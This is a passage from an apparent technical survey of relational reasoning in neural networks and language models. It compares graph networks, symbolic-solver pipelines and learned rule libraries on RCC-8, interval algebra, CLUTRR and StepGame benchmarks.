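| One copy instead of several | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Forward pass only | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Values no longer have to be probabilities | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| A standard composition formula instead of aᵢⱼ | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Changing the composition formula reduced the score to chance. Dropping the requirement that the values be probabilities was almost as damaging. It lowered the average to 0.38, though the average recovered to 0.60 when the researchers also removed the backward pass. The low score therefore came partly from losing the probabilities and partly from how the unconstrained values interacted with the backward pass.

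On much larger problems, with eight paths of 15 links, the full network still scored 0.74 on RCC-8 and 0.77 on time intervals. Khalid and Schockaert proved that some setting of its weights reproduces a simplified version of algebraic closure. However, training may not find that setting, and they acknowledge that quirks of the training data can still bias the network. Its RCC-8 scores alone don't rule out the longer shortcut, but its interval scores are harder to explain that way.

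### Family relations and the limits of built-in structure

CLUTRR, the collection of family puzzles, allows a wider comparison of designs. In the standard version, networks train on chains of two to four relations and then face chains of up to ten. A harder version limits training to chains of two or three. The results below are for the form of the task that gives the network the family graph directly, without a story to read:

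| Design | 5 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic graph network | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| R5, which learns explicit rules | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Edge transformer | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| LSTM, which reads one path as a sequence | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Graph attention network | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Relational graph convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

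All six designs are nearly perfect at five steps and differ only on longer chains. Some scores come from earlier papers, and not all designs used the same edition of the data for the harder version, so small differences in the last column mean little.

R5 also illustrates the main objection to built-in structure, that it fits only one kind of problem. R5 picks a path and collapses it with rules that each have one conclusion. This method suits family relations but was largely ineffective on RCC-8 and the interval algebra. The epistemic graph network handles both kinds of problem but failed on NoRA's off-path problems.

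Khalid and Schockaert's results suggest that the structure built into a model can be fairly general. Their network was given only a general way of composing relations and combining evidence, yet it learned the rules for regions, time and families. It was also competitive on a different task, predicting missing facts in large databases, where it gave the best results on two of eight test sets. Milder forms of structure, such as ALBERT's reuse of one layer, require even fewer assumptions about the task.

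These networks show that a small amount of training data can be enough to learn the composition table when a network's design supports it. This isn't evidence that a language model can do the same, because the networks' designers built in the part that the language models seem to miss.

### Leaving the table to a solver

A language model can also translate a problem into formal statements and leave the reasoning to a symbolic solver, a program that applies given rules exactly. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024), the model turns a story into a graph, an ordinary search finds the paths between the two people or objects, and the solver applies hand-written rules to each path.

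They tested this on StepGame, with its directions between objects, and on CLUTRR stories in plain English. A later version of the paper added GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025:

| Model | StepGame, 10 steps: alone | With solver | CLUTRR: alone | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 86.3% | 45.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.8% | 87.8% | 47.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 27.5% | 87.8% | 28.6% | 65.4% |
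| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 81.4% | 87.8% | 73.2% | 72.3% |

The solver eliminates almost all of the difference between models on StepGame. It helps much less when GPT-5 is allowed to reason, and on CLUTRR it no longer helps. On three-step StepGame problems, GPT-4o used 56 output tokens and took 2.1 seconds per problem with the solver, compared with 197 tokens and 2.9 seconds without it.

The main weakness of using a solver is the translation step. In a test with 20-sentence stories, GPT-4 Turbo extracted every fact and the question correctly in 96% of stories with a carefully designed prompt, but in only 74% with a plain one. Cohn and Blackwell point out that performance falls as problems get longer even when a solver does the inference, because the model has more statements to translate. At 99% accuracy per statement, a problem with 31 links would be translated without error about 73% of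 the time.

Someone also has to write the solver's rules. Zhang and colleagues did not try the solver on SPARTUN, a collection of spatial stories whose labels include several RCC-8 relations, because the rules would have been too difficult to write. One way around this, used in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (2025), is to have a language model write a program for a spatial reasoner that defines relations through equations and inequalities on coordinates. The reasoner can then derive what follows from the geometry.

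Zhang and colleagues' method would have to change to solve STaR problems. It derives answers from each path separately, so one wrongly extracted fact does not spoil the answers from the other paths, and a problem counts as solved if any answer is right. On STaR, the solver would have to intersect the paths instead. A mistranslated link could then eliminate the true relation, although an empty intersection would reveal an error.

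STaR prompts already give every fact in formal notation, so a solver could answer them without any language model. A perfect score from the combined system would therefore be almost no evidence of the model's ability. On stories, the useful measure of the model is how accurately it extracts the facts, which researchers should report separately from the final score.

### Keeping a library of rules

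The model can instead do the reasoning itself but look up each rule in a written list. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023), the model builds this list from solved examples. It answers up to 2,000 training questions and states each rule it uses, such as "a father's sister is an aunt". The researchers count how often each rule appears and how often the final answer is correct when it does. They keep the rules that pass a minimum on both measures and include the list in the prompt for new questions.

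On the graph version of CLUTRR, GPT-4's accuracy on chains of up to ten relations rose from 50.6% to 64.3% after it collected rules from chains of two and three. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 37.6% with the rules it collected itself, and to 48.4% with GPT-4's rules. An edge transformer trained on the same data did better, at 71.8%. On the story version, GPT-4 improved from 48.7% to 59.1%.

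As a control, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.9%. The model was therefore using the content of the rules in the library, so the result is evidence about the model itself as well as the combined system. The same control would suit STaR. If someone changes an entry in the prompt's composition table, a model that uses the table should give different answers, while one that relies on trivial paths should not.

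The library requires many extra model calls and takes up space in every prompt, so the researchers used only tasks that need at most about 500 rules. RCC-8, with 64 table entries, and the interval algebra, with 169, are both within that limit. But STaR prompts already contain the full table, so the lack of a library can't explain why the fine-tuned models failed.

Learning the table this way would also be risky, because the method scores a rule by whether the final answer was right. Suppose the model generates the rule that ec followed by ntpp gives po, leaving out tpp and ntpp. If po happens to be the answer in most of the problems where the rule appears, the incomplete rule will enter the library. CLUTRR has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a grandmother's daughter can be a mother or an aunt.
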